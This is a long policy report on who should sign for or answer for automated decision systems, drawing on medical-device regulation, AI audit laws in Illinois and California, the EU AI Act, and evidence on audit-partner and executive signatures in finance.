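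The triage company's plan might allow any threshold between 0.88 and 0.95. Before each change, the company would have to test the new value on at least 6,000 recent records, show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of the patients marked as able to wait needed urgent care, and keep abstentions at or below 25%. It could lower the threshold to 0.88 if that value passed the tests, but 0.85 would be outside the plan. The guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission and which labelling and quality-system duties apply, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Design controls still apply to changes within the plan, so someone in the company has to approve each one.

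The deployment checklist required an approval to list the changes that would end it. A change control plan instead lists the changes that can be made without a new approval. This is probably more practical for a system that changes often, because a signer who had to start again after every small update would soon be signing without reading. But the plan's tests can go out of date, for example if the test records come from hospitals that no longer resemble the ones using the device. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) reports that the Commission has proposed letting European manufacturers agree similar plans with the private bodies that certify devices.

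### Executives who could have prevented it

Even when the law holds a company responsible, its executives can be convicted personally. *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The FDA had found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse and written to him about it, and a later inspection found them again. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and that he had failed to do so, but they did not have to show intent. An executive can argue in defence that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation.

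The penalty can be much heavier. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for the owner and the chief operating officer of an Iowa egg company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. The two men, father and son, had pleaded guilty but argued that prison was unconstitutional because they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The majority replied that they were punished for their own failure to prevent the problem, not for somebody else's crime.

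Both cases concern food, but the same statute makes it a crime to ship an adulterated device, and a device is adulterated if its maker has ignored the design controls. In 2011, a Pennsylvania court sent four former executives of Synthes, a maker of surgical implants, to prison for five to nine months under this doctrine. The company had promoted a bone cement for spinal surgery and tested it on patients without authorisation. But such prosecutions are rare, so an executive might reasonably judge the risk to be small.

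This liability depends on power, whereas an engineer's seal depends on having supervised the work, so an executive cannot escape it by having someone else sign. A manager who orders the triage device onto the market before anyone has simulated a night shift is exposed to liability even if an engineer approved the release. That is an advantage over a rule that focuses on the signer, who may have had little say over the schedule or the budget. But executives are not required to understand the threshold, and the threat of liability may do little about mistakes that nobody tells them about.

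The 2026 regulation makes it easier to find out what a manufacturer's managers were told. The former rule exempted reports of internal audits and management reviews from routine inspection. FDA refused to keep the exemption, partly because regulators in other countries already see these reports. Some manufacturers had warned that the reports would become less complete or less useful. They may be right, since a manager who expects an inspector to read a report has a reason to keep bad news out of it.

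### Europe's compliance person

The EU comes closer to naming a responsible individual. Article 15 of its Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. Among other duties, this person must ensure that the company properly checks its devices before release, keeps the technical documents up to date and reports serious incidents. The person needs four years' experience in the field, or one year's experience and a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science. A lawyer with a year's experience in device regulation would therefore qualify.

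Under Article 15, the company also must not disadvantage this person for doing the job properly. NiFhaolain and colleagues wanted similar protection for their AI architect, and Article 15 gives it to someone without a professional licence. However, a company could comply by appointing somebody who checks that the right documents exist but knows little about the model they describe.

The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would loosen the rule. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU revised device rules rebalance compliance towards simplification and proportionality* (2026), it would replace the prescribed combinations of degrees and experience with a requirement for only the "requisite expertise". Small companies that use an outside person would need that person to be "available", rather than "permanently and continuously" at their disposal. The change is understandable, since smaller manufacturers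 had found the present rule difficult to meet. But an outside consultant who is merely available to each of a dozen companies is in much the same position as an engineer who stamps other people's plans.

The proposal is not yet law. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position. That position largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final version.

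### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The procedure doesn't require a prospective test on patients, and very few companies have shown that their AI devices improve patients' health (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). So a company can follow the required steps and sell a device without good evidence that it helps patients.

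Recalls give some idea of how often AI medical devices go wrong. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. More than half were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

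Devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for other differences. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also have more recalls because they have more devices in use and are better at finding faults.

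A later study makes the link with clinical evidence look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one, but the gap narrowed once the study's model accounted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Physical form made a clearer difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

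Design controls exist to catch design faults, so the causes of recalls matter more here than their number. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design was the recorded cause of 68 and device design of 13, together half the total. The share for other 510(k) devices was about 22%. But the same two causes made up 47% of recalls involving software of any kind, so the difference is weak evidence that design controls work badly for AI in particular. Software has few parts that can arrive faulty from a supplier or break in a factory, so design is bound to cause a larger share of its failures.

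An FDA study of recalls from 1983 to 1989, before design controls, attributed about 44% of the underlying quality problems to design, twice the 22% in the later figures. This comparison is too rough to credit the 1996 rule with the difference, because the two counts classify causes differently and the later one puts a quarter of recalls under "other" or "under investigation".

These studies can't show how many faults design controls prevent, because they have no comparison group of similar devices made without them. A recall is also partly a success, because somebody found the fault and the manufacturer had to act on it. A duty to record complaints, investigate possible failures and correct them might have helped the people MiDAS wrongly accused more than any signature before the launch.

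### The hospital's part

Critics of this model point out that it regulates the manufacturer much more closely than the hospital. Suppose a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year buys the triage device. At a threshold of 0.92, the device abstains on about 10,000 of them, or 27 a day. Nurses spend six minutes on each of these patients, or 1,000 hours a year. The hospital might then cut a nursing post, or it might raise the threshold after a frightening case, increasing abstentions to 15,000, without hiring anyone to handle them. Patients wait longer in both cases, even though the manufacturer has met every requirement.

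Recall statistics would mostly miss this, because the manufacturer has no faulty product to recall. Only 2 of the 162 recalls that Chen and colleagues examined listed "use error" as the cause, and the manufacturer usually supplies that information. User reports and safety notices suggest a larger problem. Ren and colleagues found reports of use problems with 31 devices, 12 of which manufacturers had recalled. The researchers suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in conditions different from the original ones.

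Defenders of the model reply that a manufacturer can do a lot to influence how customers use its device. Validation has to reflect real use, so a company that knows hospitals are short of nurses can't assume full staffing. It can fix the threshold or allow hospitals to move it only within a tested range, state the staffing the device needs, and make the software raise an alarm when patients it abstained on wait too long. US hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, which gives the manufacturer a chance to notice a pattern. And a hospital that significantly changes a device's performance or intended use might count as a "remanufacturer" under FDA's definitions, with a manufacturer's duties, though probably not if it only adjusts a setting that the manufacturer left open.

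Making the manufacturer responsible works well for the threshold but less well for staffing. A manufacturer can write "two nurses at all times" in its instructions, but it can't make the hospital employ them, and it has little reason to insist if that would lose it a customer.

The gap would be smaller for a public agency that commissions its own system. FDA's definition of a manufacturer includes a business that only develops a device's specifications. By analogy, a benefits agency that wrote the forms and decided what an unanswered questionnaire meant would count as a manufacturer, along with its contractors. Michigan's agency would have had to validate its fraud questionnaire on real claimants, some of whom would presumably have failed to return it for innocent reasons.

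Making the manufacturer responsible would still not cover an agency that bought a finished system and then understaffed the reviews, so deployers would need a separate duty. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the English NHS already requires organisations that deploy health software to have a clinician approve its safety assessment.

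## The case for independent audits and executives' signatures

Neither the manufacturer nor an engineer on an agency's staff can make the agency hire enough reviewers. Some people therefore want an outside auditor, or the executive who controls the budget, to sign instead.

The argument for an auditor rests on independence. An employed engineer who refuses to approve a claims system holds up colleagues' work and annoys the people who decide on promotions. Stephen Geskey, the lawyer who advised against the fraud logic in Michigan's MiDAS system, was on the agency's staff, and by his account nobody acted on his advice. An auditor has other clients and doesn't depend on the organization for promotion. An auditor also had no part in the choices under review, which helps even when nobody applies pressure, because people who have spent a year building a system can easily overlook the same problems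 when they review it.

The argument for an executive's signature is that executives control resources. If the invented benefits agency has hired only two reviewers, an engineer can record the shortage, but an executive can hire two more or postpone the launch. An executive who has to sign a statement that there are enough reviewers can't easily treat a shortage as someone else's responsibility.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, proposed assigning accountability for clinical AI according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. This principle helps to compare executives with auditors. An executive has plenty of authority but often knows little about how the system works, while an auditor can get the information but has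 no say over the agency's budget or timetable.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. California and New York already required such companies to publish how they manage risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification.

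The law concerns the most capable general-purpose models, not benefit or loan systems as such. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must be audited. It covers catastrophic risks, in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. The wrongful fraud findings in MiDAS would have met none of these conditions. If an agency built a claims system on a model that the law did cover, the auditor would examine the model maker's precautions but not the agency's forms.

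From 2028, each of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that the developer has complied with the Act. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with people who understand the safety of such models. An auditing firm can therefore hire the expertise it lacks, and the lead auditor might be an accountant. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results.

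The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have the power to do their job. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary, although it can forbid the auditors to take notes or remove documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

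A named person therefore signs, but no release has to wait for that signature. A developer could launch a model in February and have it audited in December. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act also does not create a licence for auditors that could be revoked for careless work.

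Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, reports the complaint that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors, since financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The firm suggests considering cybersecurity auditors. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory.

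The complaint is fair, but it may matter less in a few years. Hardly anyone took the software engineering examination when few jobs required the licence, whereas Illinois has guaranteed paid work for these auditors. The lack of agreed methods is harder to fix. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but nobody has comparable ones for judging whether a developer's precautions against a model escaping control are adequate, so the first auditors will have to rely heavily on the developer's own plan.

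California has started to organise the auditing profession. In September 2026 its governor signed two laws, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and models. The other sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The same auditors could presumably examine loan systems as well as frontier models. The registry will be more like a licence if the state removes auditors who do poor work and stops them from selling audits.

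### Executives who sign for automated decisions

California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, deal with automated decisions more directly. They cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs and health care. Before using software this way, a business must assess the risks to people's privacy, and somebody with a say in whether to go ahead must approve the assessment.

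One of the company's executives must also report to the state's privacy agency every year, with the first report due by 1 April 2028. The executive attests, under penalty of perjury, that the company carried out the assessments and that the information submitted is true. The executive must be directly responsible for the company's compliance with the risk assessment rules and know enough about the assessments to report on them accurately.

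The attestation doesn't cover much. If a loan system wrongly rejected 8% of applicants with irregular work, an executive could still sign truthfully, as long as the company had assessed the risks and reported the assessment correctly. The earlier approval is closer to a release signature because it is given before the system goes into use, by someone who can influence that decision.

The regulations also exclude many of the systems this report considers. They apply only to businesses, so a state benefits agency is exempt. California's privacy statute also exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which probably includes much of the information banks use in loan decisions.

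Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does cover government, though only federal departments, and it requires more senior approval as the stakes rise. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, and the score places it at one of four levels. These were the rules in the version of April 2023:

| Level | Impact score | Typical effects | Who must approve operation | Who may make the final decision |
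|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | No extra approval | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | No extra approval | The system |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | The department's head | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, permanent | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee | A person |

A fraud-detection system like MiDAS would probably have reached level III, because people who lose money to a wrongful penalty may suffer for years. That level would have required the department's head to approve the system and an official to make each finding of fraud. At least one qualified expert must also review any system at level II or above, so the head need not rely only on the team that built it.

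The score is the weak point because departments fill in the questionnaire themselves. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for its precautions, it can take 15% off the impact score. A system that scored 55% then drops to level II, where the department's head doesn't have to approve it and no official has to make the final decision. Good precautions may justify the lower level, but a team that is behind schedule has a reason to overstate them.

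The EU's AI Act requires providers to draw up a signed declaration for each high-risk system before selling it or putting it to use. The declaration states that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and human oversight. It gives the signer's name and function, and the provider must keep it for ten years. An agency that developed a claims system for its own use would count as the provider and would have to sign.

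This declaration is much closer to an engineer's seal than the Californian attestation, because it makes a claim about the system itself. But the signer needs no particular qualification and signs on the provider's behalf, so responsibility rests with the organisation. Providers of systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for benefits also check conformity without an outside body. These duties were delayed this summer and now begin on 2 December 2027.

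### Licensing the service itself

Another proposal would license the AI service rather than the people who approve it. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Under the bill, a company could obtain a licence to diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe through AI, and its service would count as a new kind of healthcare provider. The institute argues that patients already face long waits and that people will use AI for medical advice whatever legislators do, so bringing the services under state supervision is safer.

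Under the bill, the kind of licence a system needs would depend on how independently it acts and how urgent the patient's condition is. A system that only supplies information would not need a licence. A system that triages emergency patients would need a supervised licence if a clinician oversees it, or a fully autonomous licence if it works alone. The bill excludes software that only processes claims, so it would not cover most benefits systems.

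New licences are provisional for two years unless the company earns an earlier upgrade. To get a full licence, the company must show that its service performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. It then reports on performance every year, and the state can suspend the licence if results deteriorate. An engineer's signature cannot provide this continuing check. If an engineer approves a triage system in January and its error rate doubles in June, there is no automatic way to withdraw the approval.

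The bill also requires the company to name people to two posts, though one person may hold both. A "designated responsible official" certifies the company's filings, and a medical director, who must be a licensed physician, oversees safety protocols and escalation procedures. The medical director's duties resemble parts of the deployment checklist, but the post does not in itself make the director liable for what the system tells patients.

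The company official's signature matters most when the regulator is late. The state has 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if it needs an ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days once the official swears, under penalty of perjury, that the company meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. During that time, an executive's sworn statement replaces the state's examination. This protects companies from delays, but an understaffed regulator might let risky services through.

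Other provisions favour the companies. A rule that materially restricts what licensed services may do needs six votes from a nine-member advisory board and written evidence of a safety risk. Companies must keep every version of their system for two years so that the state can reconstruct a decision, but they don't have to keep components they can't access, such as another firm's language model. If a service is built on such a model, the missing component might well be the one that made the mistake. The institute presents the voting rule as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors. Nonalgorithmic points out that this rule and the bill's cap on some damages plainly serve AI companies' own interests, and reports that earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa this year.

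The AMA responded in November 2026 with a new policy on the boundaries of AI in medicine. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI" in its headline. In a press release, the AMA distinguished AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine. Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from the AFT, a union that represents health workers, likewise fear that the Cicero bill would hand licensed clinicians' responsibilities to machines. They may be right about the risk to patients, though they also have jobs to protect.

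The disagreement is narrower than the headline suggests. In October the AMA had published a framework that uses the word "licensure" for AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, a footnote defines this as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, not a licence to practise medicine. So the AMA accepts that an authority might approve a system for a particular function based on evidence, but it objects to treating the system as a provider. Bergman, a contributor to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, proposes a similar arrangement, in which a new federal office would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard and charge developers for it.

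A legislature could adapt the idea to benefits by letting a claims system run only while its selective error and its waiting times for human review stayed below set limits. This would address understaffing better than most signatures, because the limits would apply no matter who was to blame. But the state would be licensing its own agency and might be reluctant to switch off a system that saved it money, so someone independent would have to measure the errors and waiting times.

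### Auditors whom their clients pay

Auditors are less independent than they look, because the companies they examine usually choose and pay them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor charges a developer $400,000 a year and hopes to keep the work for five more years. If a critical report has a 50% chance of ending that work, writing one costs the auditor $1 million on average. If regulators would catch one lenient report in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh that loss. Illinois's ban on payment by results doesn't remove this incentive, because a disappointed developer can still hire someone else the next year.

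Supporters can reply that an employed engineer is in a worse position. An auditor with 20 similar clients risks 5% of the firm's income by offending one, whereas the engineer risks a whole salary. This argument is stronger for claims and loan systems, which thousands of organisations might use, than for frontier models. Few companies meet both of Illinois's thresholds, so an audit firm specialising in frontier models might depend on two or three clients.

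A better remedy is to have a regulator, rather than the company, choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act, so it would not need an entirely new way to raise the money. Assigned auditors might be less familiar with a company's systems, and the regulator would need enough expertise to choose them well.

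Independent auditors also know less about a system than the people who work on it. An auditor who visits once a year sees the documents the company kept and the staff it makes available. That may be enough to check whether the error rates came from recent claims, but not to learn that a programmer had doubts about the questionnaire and never wrote them down. The Illinois Act partly makes up for this by protecting employees who report violations or serious dangers to the authorities.

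### Executives who can't judge the system

An executive, by contrast, may have full authority over the agency but no idea whether a threshold of 0.92 is sensible. If a rule required only a signature, a busy department head could approve a system after reading a two-page summary.

The usual reply is that executives routinely sign for things they can't check personally. Chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their accounts since 2002, and researchers have measured the effects. Before signing, executives ask their subordinates for signed statements. For a claims system, the data team might certify the selective error, the head of operations the number of reviewers, and a lawyer the notices to claimants. The executive would then vouch for having chosen competent people and given them the time and freedom to object.

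Having subordinates sign statements that an executive then relies on is a reasonable way to run a large organisation, but it can push responsibility downwards. After a scandal, the executive can produce the signed statements and blame whoever supplied the wrong figure. A rule could limit this by making the executive certify certain matters personally, with no right to rely on a subordinate. Those should be matters executives control, such as the number of reviewers, the launch date and who may switch the system off.

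The timing of the signature matters too. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director whose name appeared on Michigan's fraud notices, took the post half a year after the system launched. Her predecessor would have signed for the release, but she would have had to sign a yearly attestation, which might have made her examine the system while it was still generating fraud accusations. A legislature could reasonably require both a release signature and a yearly attestation.

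Neither an independent audit nor an executive's signature would settle who judges the error rates. An executive needs someone to explain what a selective error of 3.2% leaves out, and an auditor will visit too rarely to explain it every time the agency changes a prompt or a form. An engineer or statistician on the agency's staff will usually have to do this, and that person needs protection from dismissal whether or not the law requires their signature.

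## Does signing in one's own name change conduct? Evidence from audit and finance

Proposals to require a signature, whether an engineer's or an executive's, all assume that people take more care when they have to sign. Accounting and banking are good places to test this because governments have required people in those fields to sign work they were already in charge of.

### Audit partners

One partner at an outside audit firm leads the audit of a company's annual accounts. In some countries, that partner used to sign the audit report with only the firm's name. When a government starts to require the partner's own name, researchers can compare audits before and after the change.

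Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. One common sign is the size of "abnormal accruals". Accruals are entries that record income or costs before any money changes hands, such as an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. A manager who wants to report a higher profit can lower that estimate. Researchers predict each company's normal accruals with a statistical model and treat a large gap between the prediction and the accounts as a hint that the auditor was too lenient. The measure is crude, since a company can have unusual accruals for honest reasons.

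In the United Kingdom, audit partners had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), Carcello and Li compared British companies' accounts for the first year under the rule with those for the year before. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies just reached an earnings target. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts. The results generally held in comparisons with matched American companies and with companies elsewhere in Europe. In one of these comparisons, abnormal accruals in Britain fell by a large amount, about 4% of a company's assets.

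Audit fees rose only from $475,900 to $477,000, according to the US audit regulator's explanation of its own rule on naming partners (Federal Register, 2016). The rise was statistically significant after adjustment for other differences. Partners may have worked harder without charging for it, but such a large improvement for so little extra money is a reason to ask whether the signature produced it.

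Carcello and Li acknowledge that other British rules on audits and accounts took effect at about the same time. For example, the Act that required the signature also made it a crime for an auditor to knowingly or recklessly give a misleading report. A comparison with foreign companies can't separate the effect of the signature from that of the new crime, because both applied only in Britain. It can remove the influence of the financial crisis, but only if the crisis affected auditors in each country in the same way. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that analysts of British companies were also better informed after the change, partly because of better audits. That result depends on the same date, so it has the same weakness.

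The Netherlands introduced a similar signature requirement. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no statistically significant change in the quality of Dutch companies' reported earnings. They suggested that Dutch auditors may already have felt accountable enough. The Dutch stock market is also small, so the study might have missed a modest effect.

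The American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), first considered making partners sign too. Audit firms objected that this would expose partners to more lawsuits, and the two sides settled on a weaker rule. The partner still signs only the firm's name, but for reports issued since 31 January 2017, the firm has had to name the partner in a separate form, which it may file up to 35 days after the audit report reaches the securities regulator.

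In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the first year of this rule. (Li also co-wrote the British study.) They first compared the same companies before and after the rule began. Abnormal accruals and the estimated risk of a misstatement fell, but auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls seemed to get worse. The researchers then added two groups of companies that the rule should not have affected: large companies that had already identified the partner at their annual meetings, and companies whose auditors had reported in the seven months before the rule began.

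Compared with these groups, eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no significant change. The exception was that companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings. Fees rose about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but did not rise significantly relative to the other group. Most of the apparent gains in the first comparison could therefore have come from a general trend. Anyone who evaluates a signature rule for software only by comparing error rates before and after could likewise mistake a general trend for an effect of the rule.

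The American null result is fairly informative. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall in abnormal accruals of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. The British estimate was a fall of 4.1%, more than twice the largest fall in that range. A smaller benefit is still possible. Cunningham and colleagues found lower abnormal accruals at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of being sued, but they ran dozens of such tests, and a few would look significant by chance.

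The difference between the countries has several possible explanations. Partners who sign their own names on the report may feel more responsible than those whose names appear later in a form. American partners already faced the PCAOB's inspections and a greater risk of lawsuits, so naming them may have added little. Or the British improvement may have come from the other rules. The way the American gains disappeared makes this last explanation plausible, but Carcello and Li also had comparison groups, so it is far from certain. Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* lists three studies that found clear improvements and three that found almost none.

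One year may also be too short. Restatements, in which companies correct their past accounts, are a better sign of a failed audit than abnormal accruals, but on average they take more than two years to appear. The PCAOB also expected part of the benefit to come from the records that investors could build up on each partner. Research from Taiwan, described in the Federal Register, suggests that such records are useful. When one of a partner's clients had recently restated its accounts, the partner's other clients were more likely to have errors in theirs, though this link was weaker for experienced partners. An agency could likewise use a public register of release signatures to find out whether an engineer had approved other systems that failed, even if signing had no effect on how carefully the engineer worked.

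An audit partner already leads the audit and can refuse to approve the accounts, so the studies measure only the effect of having that partner sign in their own name. A benefits agency may have nobody with that authority, as the confusion over who approved Michigan's MiDAS system suggests. A rule that gave someone the power to refuse approval of a system might have a larger effect than the audit rules did, but the audit studies don't test this.

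### Chief executives who certify the accounts

After frauds at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 required the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States to certify their financial reports. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years. A month earlier, the Securities and Exchange Commission had ordered the heads of 688 large companies to certify their accounts by 14 August, which let researchers test how investors responded. If investors thought certification made accounts more reliable, shares should have risen when executives signed and fallen when they failed to.

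*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* found neither reaction. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and found that shares in the certifying companies rose more than expected from market movements. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Among the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order, shares gained an extra 0.3% to 0.6% on the day of certification, but mainly at those that signed before the deadline. An executive who signs early shows some confidence in the accounts, not just compliance with the order.

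Share prices reflect what investors believe, not how carefully executives behave, but there is some evidence on behaviour. After the Act, companies were less likely to just meet or narrowly beat their earnings forecasts in three of the four quarters, which suggests that fewer were adjusting the figures. Abnormal accruals also fell at companies that had previously adjusted their earnings aggressively, although companies with extreme figures tend to move back towards the average anyway. The Act also created the PCAOB and introduced new reports on internal controls, and it applied to listed companies generally, which leaves no good American comparison group, so researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the signature.

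An early prosecution showed how an executive can escape responsibility. Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, faced charges that included false certification. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy maintained that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The deployment checklist, unlike a bare certificate that "the system is safe", would make this defence harder for someone who signs for a claims system, provided the file shows which error rates and staffing figures the signer saw.

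### Named managers in British banks

In 2013, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior British bankers had avoided blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, applying to banks from March 2016 and in full to insurers from December 2018. A regulator must approve senior managers before they take up their posts. Each has a written statement of the duties he or she answers for, and must take reasonable steps to carry them out. Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

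Managers say the regime has worked. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, surveyed a sample of them for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). In that survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had changed behaviour for the better. The trade association UK Finance questioned 60 senior managers at 25 banks and reached a similar conclusion, according to Mondaq, though it found less evidence of change among other staff.

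The PRA was asking firms it regulates whether its own rules worked, and it admits that such answers need caution. This is a bigger problem than the sample size, which Reid criticises in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*. The PRA's sample was about 120 firms, less than 10% of the financial institutions it could have asked, but a random sample of that size would put a figure of 95% within about four percentage points of the truth.

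Independent interviews produced more mixed results. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) reports that some interviewees described more conscientious decisions and clearer records of how managers had made them. Others complained that managers called in lawyers or avoided risks to protect themselves. These interviewees had less reason to please a regulator, but they were describing their own industry from memory.

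The figures that don't depend on managers' own opinions are less impressive:

- In an annual survey by the Banking Standards Board, 58% of staff in 2016 agreed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. In 2019, 66% did. The survey had taken in more banks in the meantime, and there was no comparison group.
- From 2014 to 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events for which they cut somebody's variable pay. The PRA could not confirm that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.
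- In about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. There were about 7,850 senior management posts, so this is roughly one case a year for every 2,200 posts.
- In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers. Firms withdrew 98, and the PRA had never formally rejected anyone.

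These figures are hard to interpret. Few disciplinary cases could mean that managers behave well or that firms prefer not to report misconduct. A firm may also withdraw a weak candidate because it expects a refusal, in which case the approval process has screened out the candidate without a formal rejection.

The PRA had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, but the cases it had completed mostly concerned earlier rules. This lack of enforcement may not matter much, since *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) concludes that enforcement appears to matter mainly for the signal it sends. Even if a fine is unlikely, a manager may prepare more carefully for a meeting with a supervisor who can ask about a duty held in the manager's own name. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold people to account.

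One of the few fines concerned a decision much like releasing an automated decision system. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers were locked out. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. The bank had to pay £48.65 million. The launch went badly even though a named manager was answerable for the work under the new regime. One failure can't show how many others the regime prevented, but the fine shows that a regulator can hold a manager responsible for a system that an outside company built.

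The UK government wants to halve the regime's burden while keeping named managers responsible. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove the certification of less senior staff, including the yearly renewal, from statute and to let firms appoint some senior managers without a regulator's prior approval. Regulators would write any replacement rules. These changes need legislation, and Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) reports that the King's Speech of May 2026 included a bill on the subject. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main financial regulator, has already relaxed some of its own rules, and most of the changes in its *PS26/6* (2026) took effect in April.

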